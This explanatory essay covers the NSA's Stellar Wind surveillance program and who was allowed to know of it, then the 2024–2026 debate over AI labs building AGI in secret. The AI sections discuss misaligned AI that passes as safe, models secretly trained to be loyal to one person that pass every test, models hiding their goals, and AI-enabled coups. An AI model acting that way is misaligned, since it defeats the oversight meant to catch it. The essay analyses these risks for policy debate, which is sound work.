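David Addington, Vice President Cheney's lawyer, drafted the authorization. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, advised him on the technology, but nobody else at the agency took part in the drafting. Addington usually delivered the renewals by hand, and Hayden kept them in a safe.

Hayden could give access to the people who ran the program or used its results, and he later passed that authority to the program's manager. He needed White House approval to brief members of Congress, judges, the phone companies' outside lawyers, or the NSA's inspector general. Justice Department lawyers also needed White House approval for access. In practice, getting that approval meant persuading Addington or Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance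 Program* (2009).

The NSA gave more than 190 people access in the first month and more than 500 by June 2002. By January 2007 the total was 3,033:

| Where they worked | People given access |
|---|---|
| NSA | 1,936 |
| FBI | 467 |
| CIA | 460 |
| Justice Department, apart from the FBI | 64 |
| Congress, including staff | 60 |
| FISA court | 14 |
| White House | 14 |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 13 |
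| Defense Department, apart from the NSA | 5 |

About 94% of the people given access to the program worked for the three agencies that ran it or used its results. The figures for the Justice Department, Congress and the court are misleadingly high, because many of the people counted got access only after the press exposed the program. At the end of 2003, five people at the Justice Department had access.

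The presiding judge was the only member of the FISA court who knew about the program until January 2006. When Colleen Kollar-Kotelly became presiding judge in 2002, officials let her read a short legal memo but not keep it to study. In 2003 one company's general counsel wanted an outside lawyer's opinion before helping the NSA. The agency decided the company's help wasn't worth the risk of telling more people and dropped the request.

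Even inside the NSA, most operations staff, including the official who approved targets for content collection, weren't allowed to read the authorization they were carrying out. They relied on the agency's lawyers to explain it. The NSA's inspector general found that this was a main cause of two early violations. He had no access to the program until August 2002, ten months after it began. In February 2003 his office learned of violations that nobody had reported to the usual overseers, because none of them had clearance to see such a report.

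### One lawyer's opinion

For the first 20 months, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI knew about Stellar Wind. Attorney General John Ashcroft learned of it on the day he first certified it as legal. James Baker, who ran the department's intelligence office, apparently got access only because he had come across signs that such a program existed. John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, wrote the legal opinions supporting the program.

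Other lawyers in the office normally check each opinion and the head of the office approves it, but Yoo worked on this one alone. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, had no access to the program and didn't know that Yoo was advising the White House about it. Yoo's first opinion directly supporting the program was dated November 2, 2001, four weeks after the program started. In it, he told Ashcroft that secrecy and lack of time had prevented the usual review.

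The NSA's lawyers couldn't check Yoo's work either. When the agency's general counsel asked to see the opinion, Addington refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone line. In December 2003, Addington also refused a request from the NSA's inspector general and deputy general counsel. The NSA therefore didn't know why its collection was supposed to be legal, and Yoo had written the legal argument without fully understanding what the agency collected. Ashcroft relied on Yoo and certified the program about 20 times. Hayden was reassured partly by Ashcroft's signature and partly by his own lawyers, who told him the program was legal but didn't write down their reasoning.

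Gonzales defended the short list, telling the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that national security required limiting access to people "who were absolutely essential." He said the program couldn't run without technical staff, while extra lawyers were less valuable because all lawyers would "have opinions" about it. He also thought Ashcroft could have asked the president for more help. Ashcroft asked unsuccessfully for his deputy and his chief of staff to be given access, but he declined to be interviewed, so it's unclear how hard he pressed.

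The inspector general thought this reasoning was shortsighted, and a rough calculation supports that view. With 500 people already informed, telling five more lawyers would have raised the yearly chance of a leak by about a tenth of a percentage point at most, whether each person's chance of leaking was the 1% assumed earlier or Grimes's highest estimate. The White House may have worried more about another lawyer objecting than about a leak.

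### What the next lawyers found

Yoo left in May 2003, and the White House chose Patrick Philbin, another Justice Department lawyer, to take over his work on the program. Philbin soon had doubts. He persuaded Addington to give Jack Goldsmith, who became head of the Office of Legal Counsel that October, access to the program. James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, also gained access early in 2004.

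They found that Yoo's opinions misdescribed some of what the NSA was collecting. Yoo had argued that Congress never clearly meant FISA to restrict the president's surveillance for national security. He didn't mention the section of FISA that allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant to restrict such surveillance in wartime. He also didn't discuss the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, a leading case on what a president can do without Congress. A colleague would probably have noticed both omissions on a first reading.

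By March 2004 the lawyers had concluded that they couldn't support the bulk collection of internet metadata, and the department refused to certify the program. Bush renewed it on March 11 with Gonzales's certification instead. He met Comey the next day and, by Comey's account, didn't seem to have heard the full objections, although his staff had known about them for weeks. If so, the president had approved the short list of lawyers cleared for the program but learned late what they thought, much as Weber would have expected.

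Senior officials at the Justice Department and the FBI prepared to resign, and within days Bush ordered changes. The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk on March 26. That month it also stopped using the program against Iraq's intelligence service, a use Bush had allowed around the time of the 2003 invasion. In May, Goldsmith and Philbin finished a 108-page opinion that based the program's legality mainly on Congress's September 2001 authorization of military force.

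The dispute led to limited changes. The NSA continued to collect phone records and the content of calls and messages. On July 14, after a pause of less than four months, the FISA court allowed it to resume collecting internet metadata in bulk, but only from specified data links and with fewer people able to use the data. The collection was almost the same as before, but a judge now had to renew permission about every 90 days.

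### How much the longer list explains

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that additional lawyers produced a more accurate and thorough legal analysis. Daniel Levin, who later ran the Office of Legal Counsel, said the newer opinions were better because several people had contributed, not because those people were smarter than Yoo.

But the longer list wasn't the only change. Philbin first had doubts when he had replaced Yoo and was the only lawyer from his side of the department working on the question. He had a background in telecommunications law, so changing the lawyer may have mattered as much as adding one. It was also easier to say no by late 2003, because the panic after the attacks had faded and the 30-day emergency measure was two years old.

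The new lawyers also had unusual leverage because the authorization expired every month or two and, by custom, the attorney general certified each renewal. The inspector general couldn't interview most of the White House officials involved but thought the prospect of mass resignations was a significant reason for the change. Hundreds of NSA employees had known about the program since 2001, and the agency's own lawyers and inspector general had considered the bulk collection legal. A hundred more people like them would probably have changed nothing, like the extra CIA officers in Pozen's hypothetical assassination plot.

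Ordinary review can fail too. In the same period, Yoo wrote opinions on interrogating detainees with help from at least one other lawyer, Philbin reviewed them, and Bybee approved them. One of these, a 2002 memo on the law against torture, leaked in June 2004. The Office of Legal Counsel then withdrew it, and the DOJ Office of Professional Responsibility investigated how it came to be written.

The lawyers who reassessed Stellar Wind applied an easier test than usual, and part of the program still failed it. The national security blog emptywheel (2015) highlighted the inspector general's explanation that the Office of Legal Counsel looks for the best view of the law when it reviews a proposed action, but may ask only whether there are reasonable arguments for continuing one already under way.

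The longer list therefore probably explains why the errors were discovered in 2003 and not later, but the threat of resignations better explains why the White House did something about them.

### What the briefed members did

Hayden pressed the White House to let him inform Congress, and it agreed after some hesitation. On October 25, 2001, he and White House officials briefed the Gang of Four. By the time the press exposed the program in December 2005, members and staff had received 17 briefings.

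Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Cheney by hand on July 17, 2003, after one of these briefings. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. Because he couldn't consult staff or counsel, he wrote, "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." He kept a sealed copy and released it after the program became public, but the letter had little other effect.

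Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said Rockefeller had repeatedly supported the program. He added that senators have real tools for influencing a president, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." Hayden recalled that nobody in his many briefings suggested stopping the program. He said he didn't just flip through slides, and that the meetings lasted as long as members wanted.

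On March 10, 2004, while the Justice Department was refusing to certify the program, Cheney called an emergency meeting of the Gang of Eight. The White House invited nobody from the Justice Department, so the members heard about the department's objections from people who disagreed with those objections. Gonzales's notes recorded individual concerns, but he said the consensus was to continue. Nancy Pelosi, Tom Daschle and Rockefeller later disputed his account, and Pelosi's office said she had made her disagreement clear. Hayden gave the members' support as one of his three reasons for continuing without the attorney general's certification, so the meeting probably made the program harder to stop.

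*New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Jane Harman's 2006 complaint about notes, lawyers and colleagues, which came out of the argument over this program. Harman had been in the briefings since 2003, and when the story broke she called the program essential and said its disclosure had done damage. But she objected to how few people in Congress knew about it. She had a strong legal case, because the eight-member procedure didn't cover this program. According to the Federation, Dennis Blair and Leon Panetta, President Obama's first CIA director, both told the Senate that it wasn't a covert action.

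Both accounts can be true. Members may well have let the program continue without objecting, but their silence is weak evidence that they approved, because they couldn't ask a lawyer. Roberts exaggerated how much one senator could do alone, but Rockefeller could have done more than write a letter. He could, for instance, have told the rest of his committee, as Bayh had done in the 1970s.

### What the program was worth

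Before the September 2001 attacks, the CIA knew about two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, but failed to get the information to the FBI agents who could have looked for them. Hayden said that the NSA would almost certainly have identified both men if the program had existed then. It might have, but sharing what the CIA already knew was another possible remedy.

The FBI tried to measure the program's value by counting leads that helped identify a terrorist, deport a suspected one or recruit an informant. In its first study, 1.2% of the leads did so, and in its second, none did. The inspector general concluded that the information helped in some cases but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, replied that he wouldn't judge a program by its percentage of hits. A rare lead that stopped an attack would justify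 a lot of wasted ones, but nobody publicly identified such a lead.

Secrecy made the information less useful. FBI agents received phone numbers with little explanation of why they mattered. At the CIA, senior managers made up much of the early access list, and officials said it included too few of the analysts who could have used the reports.

### The 2005 disclosure and the 2008 law

On December 16, 2005, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA was intercepting Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Its editors had held the story for about a year at the administration's request. One source was Thomas Tamm, a lawyer in the Justice Department's intelligence office. Tamm told *Newsweek* in 2008 that he never had access to the program but found out about it after noticing that officials handled certain wiretap applications in an odd way.

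The next day, Bush confirmed the interception of content but not the bulk collection of metadata. He called the disclosure shameful and said it had helped the enemy, a claim outsiders had no way to check.

Publicity quickly gave outsiders more control over the program. The other FISA court judges got briefings within weeks. One phone company no longer wanted to hand over call records on the president's authorization alone, so the government obtained a court order for them in May 2006. In January 2007 the court began authorizing content collection and imposed stricter conditions, and the number of foreign phone numbers and addresses the NSA was monitoring fell from 11,000 to 3,000. The last presidential authorization expired that February.

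Congress then restored much of the power. A temporary law in August 2007 and the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 let the government collect foreigners' communications inside the United States without a warrant for each target. This authority was broader than the part of the program that Bush had acknowledged. The 2008 act also protected the phone companies from lawsuits over their help.

The act did require the inspectors general to investigate. They finished in July 2009, but the public got only a summary. The National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) describes the group's lawsuit to obtain the legal opinions, which were still secret. *The New York Times* had to sue for the full Justice Department review. The government released part of it in April 2015, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2016)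 published more the next January.

### The 2013 disclosure and the 2015 law

The bulk collection of phone records continued under secret court orders. In 2011, before Congress voted to renew the law behind those orders, the administration supplied a classified paper about the program for members to read. The Senate intelligence committee offered it to other senators, but the House committee didn't pass it on to other representatives, some of whom had just been elected. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the program, asked James Clapper in public whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly." Wyden couldn't lawfully explain outside Congress why this was wrong.

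That June *The Guardian* published an order it had received from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. More than eleven years had passed since Bush's authorization, and seven since the first court order for phone records. The next month the House voted 217 to 205 against cutting off money for the collection.

Publicity also made it possible to sue. In 2007 a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to the earlier program because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the NSA had listened to them. The Verizon order showed whose records the government was taking, and in May 2015 another appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the bulk collection.

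Officials first said that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other activities. Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, later conceded that the phone records had been critical in only one or two. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Six months later, however, the board said that surveillance under the 2008 law had helped uncover terrorist plots.

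The damage from Snowden's disclosures is harder to assess. In 2016 the House intelligence committee called it "tremendous" and said most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Much of the evidence was classified, so readers had to trust officials who had been wrong about the value of the phone records. But Snowden took far more than he needed to expose the phone records program, and some of the material very likely helped foreign governments avoid surveillance.

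In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed a court order to search them. The law also had the FISA court consult outside lawyers on new legal questions and required the government to publish the court's important rulings, at least in summary. The NSA stopped using the new phone records system in 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed the following year. Congress renewed the 2008 law's central surveillance power in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

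## The debate over developing advanced AI in secret, 2024–2025

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that accused American AI companies of guarding their secrets far too carelessly. Ten months later Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, warned that the same companies would soon hide too much from the public. Both expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the best humans at all mental work, within a few years. They also expected AGI to set off an "intelligence explosion", speeding up AI research so much that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would soon follow.

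The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner worried mostly about secrets that a thief could use, while Kokotajlo worried mostly about secrets that keep the public from judging what a company is doing.

### What an AI developer can hide

AI developers have at least six kinds of information that they might keep secret:

| Information | What secrecy protects | What outsiders lose |
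|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model itself, since a thief with the weights and enough chips can run it without safeguards | The ability to run and alter the model themselves |
| Training methods, including code and research findings | The developer's lead over competitors and foreign governments | Early warning of a risky design, and the chance to check the research |
| Capabilities, meaning what the newest models can do | The company's freedom from public alarm, new regulation and rivals who would speed up | Any reason to start asking questions |
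| The goals and rules a developer trains a model to follow | Mostly the developer's reputation, though some details could help people get around the rules | The ability to tell a mistake from an intention |
| Safety evidence, such as test results | Weak points that an attacker could use, and some trade secrets | The chance to find errors before the developer relies on the evidence |
| Who uses the models, and for what | Customers' privacy and military plans | A way to notice who is gaining power from them |

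A developer can keep some parts of its AI work secret and make others public. Millions of people can use a model over the internet, for example, while the company keeps the weights on its own computers. Training methods are harder to protect because researchers remember them and can explain some in one conversation.

Hiding capabilities probably narrows control the most, since people who don't know what a model can do won't ask about its goals or its safety tests. Outsiders generally assume that AI companies have unreleased models, so the existence of these models is a shallow secret in Pozen's terms. But if one of them could run a research program by itself, that ability could be a deep secret.

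### The case for tighter secrecy

Aschenbrenner made his case in *Lock Down the Labs*, the essay's chapter on security. A finished AI model is a large file, and a government that copied it would get the results of years of work and enormous spending. He most feared a theft just as AI became able to do AI research, because China could then use copies of the stolen model to develop better ones, and the United States would lose its lead.

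He saw this as a safety problem as well as a military one. A country a year or two ahead can stop for six months without losing its lead if its safety tests look bad, but a country a month or two ahead probably can't.

He thought training methods needed protection even sooner than weights, because companies were already inventing the methods AGI would use. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, two years of secret progress would be worth about ten times as much computing power, and four years about a hundred times as much. He guessed that American limits on chip sales raised Chinese developers' computing costs only about threefold.

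Thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, he wrote, but probably only dozens needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. He cited an indictment alleging that a Google employee copied AI code out by pasting it into a note-taking program and converting the notes to PDFs. He thought that vetting and monitoring employees and limiting what each could see would stop much ordinary theft. Stopping a determined intelligence service would also require data centers cut off from outside networks, security clearances, limits on employees' freedom to leave, and research inside rooms built for classified work, much of which he thought only a government could provide.

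Aschenbrenner also had a good historical example. Leo Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish his 1940 measurements suggesting that graphite might work in a reactor. Early the next year a German physicist measured graphite incorrectly, and without Fermi's figures to correct the error, the German program turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the German effort, which is probably too strong, since Germany also decided against an all-out program. But Fermi's silence did the Americans very little harm. Still, it is much easier to justify hiding measurements from Germany than hiding a whole program from Congress.

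Tighter security also slows a company's own staff. Aschenbrenner considered a 10% slowdown worth accepting to keep the American lead. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* agrees that AI companies are far from able to resist state hackers, but warns that the security needed to do so would also greatly slow safety research. A company's staff might then have a poor understanding of the model they had protected from theft.

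Aschenbrenner predicted that without better security, the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. Outsiders can't easily check this, because neither a spy agency nor the company it stole from is likely to disclose the theft of an idea.

### A government project with formal checks

In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would be running AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He expected something like a joint venture, in which AI and cloud companies would work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He didn't think the government would necessarily nationalize the labs. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars.

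He wanted a government project partly because he didn't trust chief executives with this much power and thought some of them might become able to overthrow the government. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American military power. He wrote that the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably meant OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and lost the resulting fight within days.

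He didn't want to repeat all of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. In a footnote, he noted that Congress and the vice president hadn't known about the bomb, and suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also calls for strong oversight, with mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command to keep any one person or group from using superintelligence unchecked. The comparison is awkward because the nuclear chain of command restrains generals much better than it restrains a US president, who can order a strike without anyone else's agreement.

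Both proposals deal mainly with formal control. A senator could vote on the project's director without being able to tell whether the director's safety tests were any good. A group of a few hundred researchers would probably also be smaller than the group that knew the Manhattan Project's goal.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he treats AI as a national security contest, and argues that this way of thinking has made great powers worse at dealing with shared threats. It also faults him for neglecting a possible pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questions the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's dates. As of December 2026, the leading American developers are still separate private companies, though his forecast has until 2028 to come true.

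### Kokotajlo's argument, premise by premise

Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025. He began by guessing that AI companies typically have a major new capability for three to nine months before they announce it.

He offered no data for this, but even a short gap could matter a great deal if AI speeds up research. If research became ten times faster, six months of secrecy would hide progress that normally takes five years.

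He predicted that leaders would try to keep AGI secret for longer than usual because they would fear public anger, competitors who might race harder, and officials who might shut them down. He compared them to the Manhattan Project's managers, who he said hid the project from Congress partly for fear of losing their funding. That fear was probably mistaken, but an AI company would have more reason for it, since AGI could threaten millions of jobs and there is no world war to make people accept it.

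Keeping the secret would also get easier, because AGI could do much of the research and the project would need fewer people. Only a few dozen people would check whether the newest models were aligned, meaning that they really had the goals their developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read the results and decide what to do. They might have to decide whose orders a model should follow if the company and the government disagreed, or whether to accept a weaker model whose thinking they could monitor. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Kokotajlo expected equally serious arguments about AGI, but thought they would rely less on calculation and more on speculation.

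Kokotajlo argued that even leaders with the worst motives would want to tell the White House about a secret AI project. If an employee exposed the project to a president who had never heard of it, the president might shut it down. A president who had already agreed to help protect it from China would be more likely to call the employee a traitor. The president also couldn't evaluate the safety evidence alone and would hesitate to bring in many experts, since each might leak.

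Similarly, in March 2004 Hayden cited the support of briefed members of Congress as a reason to continue Stellar Wind. The White House's 2026 order on classified benchmarking fits Kokotajlo's prediction that some officials would learn things the public doesn't, but it is not evidence that company leaders shared information with them to guard against whistleblowers.

Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI that was misaligned while the people in charge believed it was fine. If they did get the alignment right, the same small group would have unprecedented power, and even good people would be tempted to misuse it. (A footnote gives rough probabilities, but their labels don't match his own list of outcomes and they add up to 95%, so they are hard to use.)

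The leak formula from earlier also shows why the number of reviewers might matter. If each researcher who sees a safety argument has a 1% chance of noticing a fatal flaw in it, 30 researchers would have about a 26% chance of catching the flaw, and 300 would have about a 95% chance. Each additional reviewer also raises the chance of a leak. The 1% is again invented, and people with the same training tend to miss the same things. More reviewers also wouldn't help if no method yet existed that could detect the flaw, which is quite possible with a model that hides its goals.

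### Fewer people who can refuse

Groves couldn't build the bomb without his workers, so scientists such as Oppenheimer and Franck could bargain for concessions.

A company that can replace its researchers with AI doesn't have to bargain with them and can dismiss a critic without stopping work. Groves's workers could hurt the project by quitting, but automation makes quitting much less damaging. Control could therefore become narrower than it was in 1945, even if the company's rules were no stricter than Groves's.

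Automation also lowers the risk of a leak. If 500 people know about a model for six months, and each has the 1% yearly chance of leaking assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak is about 92%. If only 30 people know, it is about 14%. At Grimes's highest estimate, the figures are 6% and 0.4%. Copies of an AI model don't socialize or take jobs with competitors, and a company can read everything they write and erase their memories.

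An AI model could in principle refuse an order or report wrongdoing, and Kokotajlo included this among the choices developers would have to make. But the people who train the model would decide whether it objects, and they may be the people it should object to. Human employees, by contrast, have moral views that their employer didn't give them.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also published in April 2025, applies this reasoning to the seizure of power. Anyone attempting a coup has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Leaders who replaced those people with AI systems loyal only to themselves would no longer need to persuade them.

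The report also describes two dangers that depend more directly on secrecy. The first is that a few people might get exclusive access to AI that was better than any human at strategy, hacking or weapons design, while the rest of the government had weaker models or none. The second is that someone might train an AI system to be secretly loyal to them, so that it passed every test and then served them at a crucial moment. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The report recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the best models.

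These forecasts concern systems more capable than today's, but there is some evidence that companies can already give models agendas without telling users. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a July 2026 proposal linked to Kokotajlo's later forecasting work, says that xAI and Google appear to have done so occasionally, and blatantly enough to get caught. A badly hidden slant is far less serious than a plan for a coup, but a better hidden slant might not have been discovered.

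### The silo in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and several colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. He told Lawfare that at each point they wrote down their best guess about what would happen next. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a model called Agent-2 in January 2027 and decides not to release it. The people who know its full capabilities are the team working on it, the company's leadership and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies. OpenBrain informs the executive branch because almost nobody else could stop the project.

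In the AI 2027 scenario, the Pentagon requires clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models by May 2027. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics, and people sympathetic to AI safety, whom it regards as possible whistleblowers. Losing them barely slows the project because AI does so much of the work. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it had defined deployment as release outside the company, so the institute is told nothing.

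The remaining staff have a little leverage. In June, AI makes OpenBrain's research on training methods ten times faster than normal, and removing all the humans would halve that pace. The company could therefore lose every researcher in a dispute and still advance about five times faster than it would without AI.

In AI 2027, the public learns more in July. Trailing companies release models nearly as good as OpenBrain's were in January, and OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and selling a cheaper version of its newest model. In one of the scenario's endings, a committee of company leaders and officials controls an aligned superintelligence. The committee mostly uses its power well, but nobody outside it could have forced it to.

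As of December 2026, the silo is still a month away on the scenario's timeline, and the scenario's creators have pushed back some of their dates. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for when AI would outperform the best human programmers. According to a note from December 2025, one forecaster's median had been 2030 when the scenario came out. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, which makes it easier to believe that a developer could manage with far fewer people. But that alone doesn't show that a developer would choose to hide what its models can do.

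### One Western project or several

Aschenbrenner regarded a single government-led project as more or less inevitable. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disagrees, because the government could also supervise several companies through contracts and regulation. It compares the two arrangements on three points:

| | Merging the projects could help | Merging the projects could hurt |
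|---|---|---|
| Racing | Western companies would have no Western rivals to beat | China might speed up in response, and companies would stop checking each other's work |
| Security | There would be fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them | A single project would be a more tempting target, and a very large one could have more staff and buildings to guard |
| Power | Careful rules could limit what the project may do | Nobody else in the West would have comparable models, and the project would be closer to the government |

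Forethought thinks merging AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but it is very uncertain. It suggests that a single project might only train basic models and test them for safety, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. But it hasn't seen a convincing plan for holding a very powerful project to those limits.

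Competitors are especially useful for detecting secret wrongdoing. Their researchers understand the technology and already have similar models, so they may notice a suspicious claim without access to the other company's secrets. If the government moved all these researchers into one project, they would become insiders who needed permission to speak.

Security is the best argument on Aschenbrenner's side. If five companies know how to build AGI, a foreign government only has to steal from the one with the weakest security. Forethought thinks the government could set high security standards for all of them, but concedes that its own researchers aren't security experts.

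### Could a company really keep AGI quiet?

Some skeptics doubt that a company could pull far ahead in private, because progress may speed up gradually, with several competitors close behind and too few chips to run all the experiments. A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that outsiders already know which problems developers need to solve next, so they could guess what a company nine months ahead had achieved. The data centers would also be too big to hide.

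Satellite photographs can't show whether a data center is serving customers or designing the next model. Checking whether a model is safe also takes more than a good guess about its abilities. Even if progress sped up gradually, companies that kept releasing models at the same rate would have more progress to hide between releases.

A stronger reason for doubt is that companies need money. Selling models helps pay for chips, attracts employees and impresses investors, and if a company holds back a product, a competitor may sell something similar. Through December 2026, the leading companies have kept selling very capable models while holding some stronger ones back. But competition only pushes a company to release a model good enough to keep its customers, so it can sell an older or smaller one and keep the best for its own research. The commercial argument for releasing the best model weakens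 as that research becomes more valuable.

### Kokotajlo's compromise

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race to AGI worse. By 2025 he had decided that competitors would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out what was happening whether or not the American public did.

He had already proposed some disclosure rules with Dean Ball, a policy analyst, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but they agreed on four measures:

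- Developers would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, possibly through a government institute that kept the company's name secret.
- They would publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow.
- They would publish safety cases, which explain why a developer thinks its models won't cause a catastrophe. They could redact trade secrets and wouldn't need official approval.
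- The law would protect employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo went further, proposing that once a company's models reached certain scores, it should publish its best internal results on every capability it tracks. The company would keep the weights secret but give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to all the models it was still using internally. Employees could criticize the safety case in public without prior approval.

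He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to work on the safety cases, but conceded that the same small group would still make the decisions. Outsiders would know more but have no new authority, so they would have to rely on publicity, Congress or the courts. Those ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, but it took two years from Snowden's disclosure, which would probably be far too slow in an intelligence explosion.

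Ten thousand researchers couldn't keep much secret. If each had a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, about 100 would leak something each year. They would see only what the models write and do, so none of them could leak the weights or the code. But a competitor could still learn which kinds of research had paid off and use that knowledge to raise money. It could also train its own models on the models' leaked answers, a technique called distillation.

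Several commenters on Kokotajlo's post worried about this. One defender replied that what mattered was how a rule binding every company would affect their total spending on safety. A skeptic pointed out that the most careful companies may also have the best security, so compulsory disclosure could hurt them more than it hurt reckless ones. I don't think anyone has good enough evidence to settle this. The answer depends on whether a company with a bigger lead would spend the extra time on safety.

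Misuse looks easier to manage if companies monitor the researchers. One commenter suggested that people, with help from AI, could check about one in a thousand transcripts. Another was skeptical of most misuse worries at this scale, except those about biology.

A more pessimistic commenter thought openness wouldn't spread power. The commenter predicted that if a developer announced AGI and invited the world to help choose its goals, the government would take over, and that even if it didn't, no existing voting system could give humanity a meaningful say. The commenter may be right about who would end up in charge, but a few dozen people working in secret would still be no better at finding flaws in a model.

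### When disclosure would start

Some companies have supported a narrower kind of openness. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues for requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks and system cards, which summarize what they know about a model. Anthropic's draft rules would require a system card when a company deployed a new model or added a substantial new capability to an old one. Ball and Kokotajlo would instead tie disclosure to when the company first observed the capability. If "deployed" means released to customers, Anthropic's rule could leave outsiders uninformed for the three to nine months that worried Kokotajlo. In *AI 2027*, Britain remains uninformed because deployment is defined this way.

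The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would end most secrecy about training methods too. Under an agreement between the United States and China, developers would publish nearly all their code, experiments and research findings, but keep the weights and some of the data secret. The public could buy time on the same computers to run their own experiments.

The plan estimates how much of the world's new knowledge about training methods would leak under three arrangements: about 67% with near-total openness, 47% if researchers worked inside a secure area and auditors published redacted reports, and 14% if the researchers could neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside. The plan calls these very rough guesses. If they are anywhere near right, shutting out the public would protect only another fifth of that knowledge unless the developers also confined their researchers.

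The plan accepts these leaks because it treats bad regulation as more dangerous than secret projects using stolen methods. Aschenbrenner would probably reverse that ranking, which would justify much more secrecy. The plan also admits that total openness might discourage companies from running tests that could embarrass them, and that the leading companies and much of the executive branch would probably oppose it.

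In practice, AI companies disclosed far less than this in 2026. *Total Research Transparency Would Be Nice*, written after a months-long effort to inform the public about risks at AI companies, objects that outside evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish.

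## Secrecy inside AI companies, 2025–2026

OpenAI was dividing up its research well before Kokotajlo forecast secret silos. The company called the practice "information tenting", the *Financial Times* reported in July 2025. During the development of o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, employees had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing the model in a shared office. The newspaper also reported fingerprint scans at some doors and a rule that blocked internet connections unless someone approved them. One insider complained that people had access to either everything or nothing.

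OpenAI reportedly sped up these measures after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which tenting can't prevent because anyone who can use a model can copy its answers. But tenting can protect training methods that a competitor would want even more.

### What the other developers restrict

Google DeepMind has tightened its rules on publishing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One employee said the lab had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT to avoid looking hostile. A person close to the lab denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

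Anthropic has said most about protecting model weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its network. These controls stop a thief from copying the weights, which are a very large file, but they do little to stop employees from understanding the model. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in 2023 that it also compartmentalized its most valuable training methods.

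The companies' main reasons for secrecy are theft and competition, which are sound reasons for hiding methods but weaker ones for hiding research on risks. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI employees who tried to publish such research, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine. Kokotajlo had already left the company on bad terms, so his account alone isn't conclusive.

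### Models that outsiders can't use

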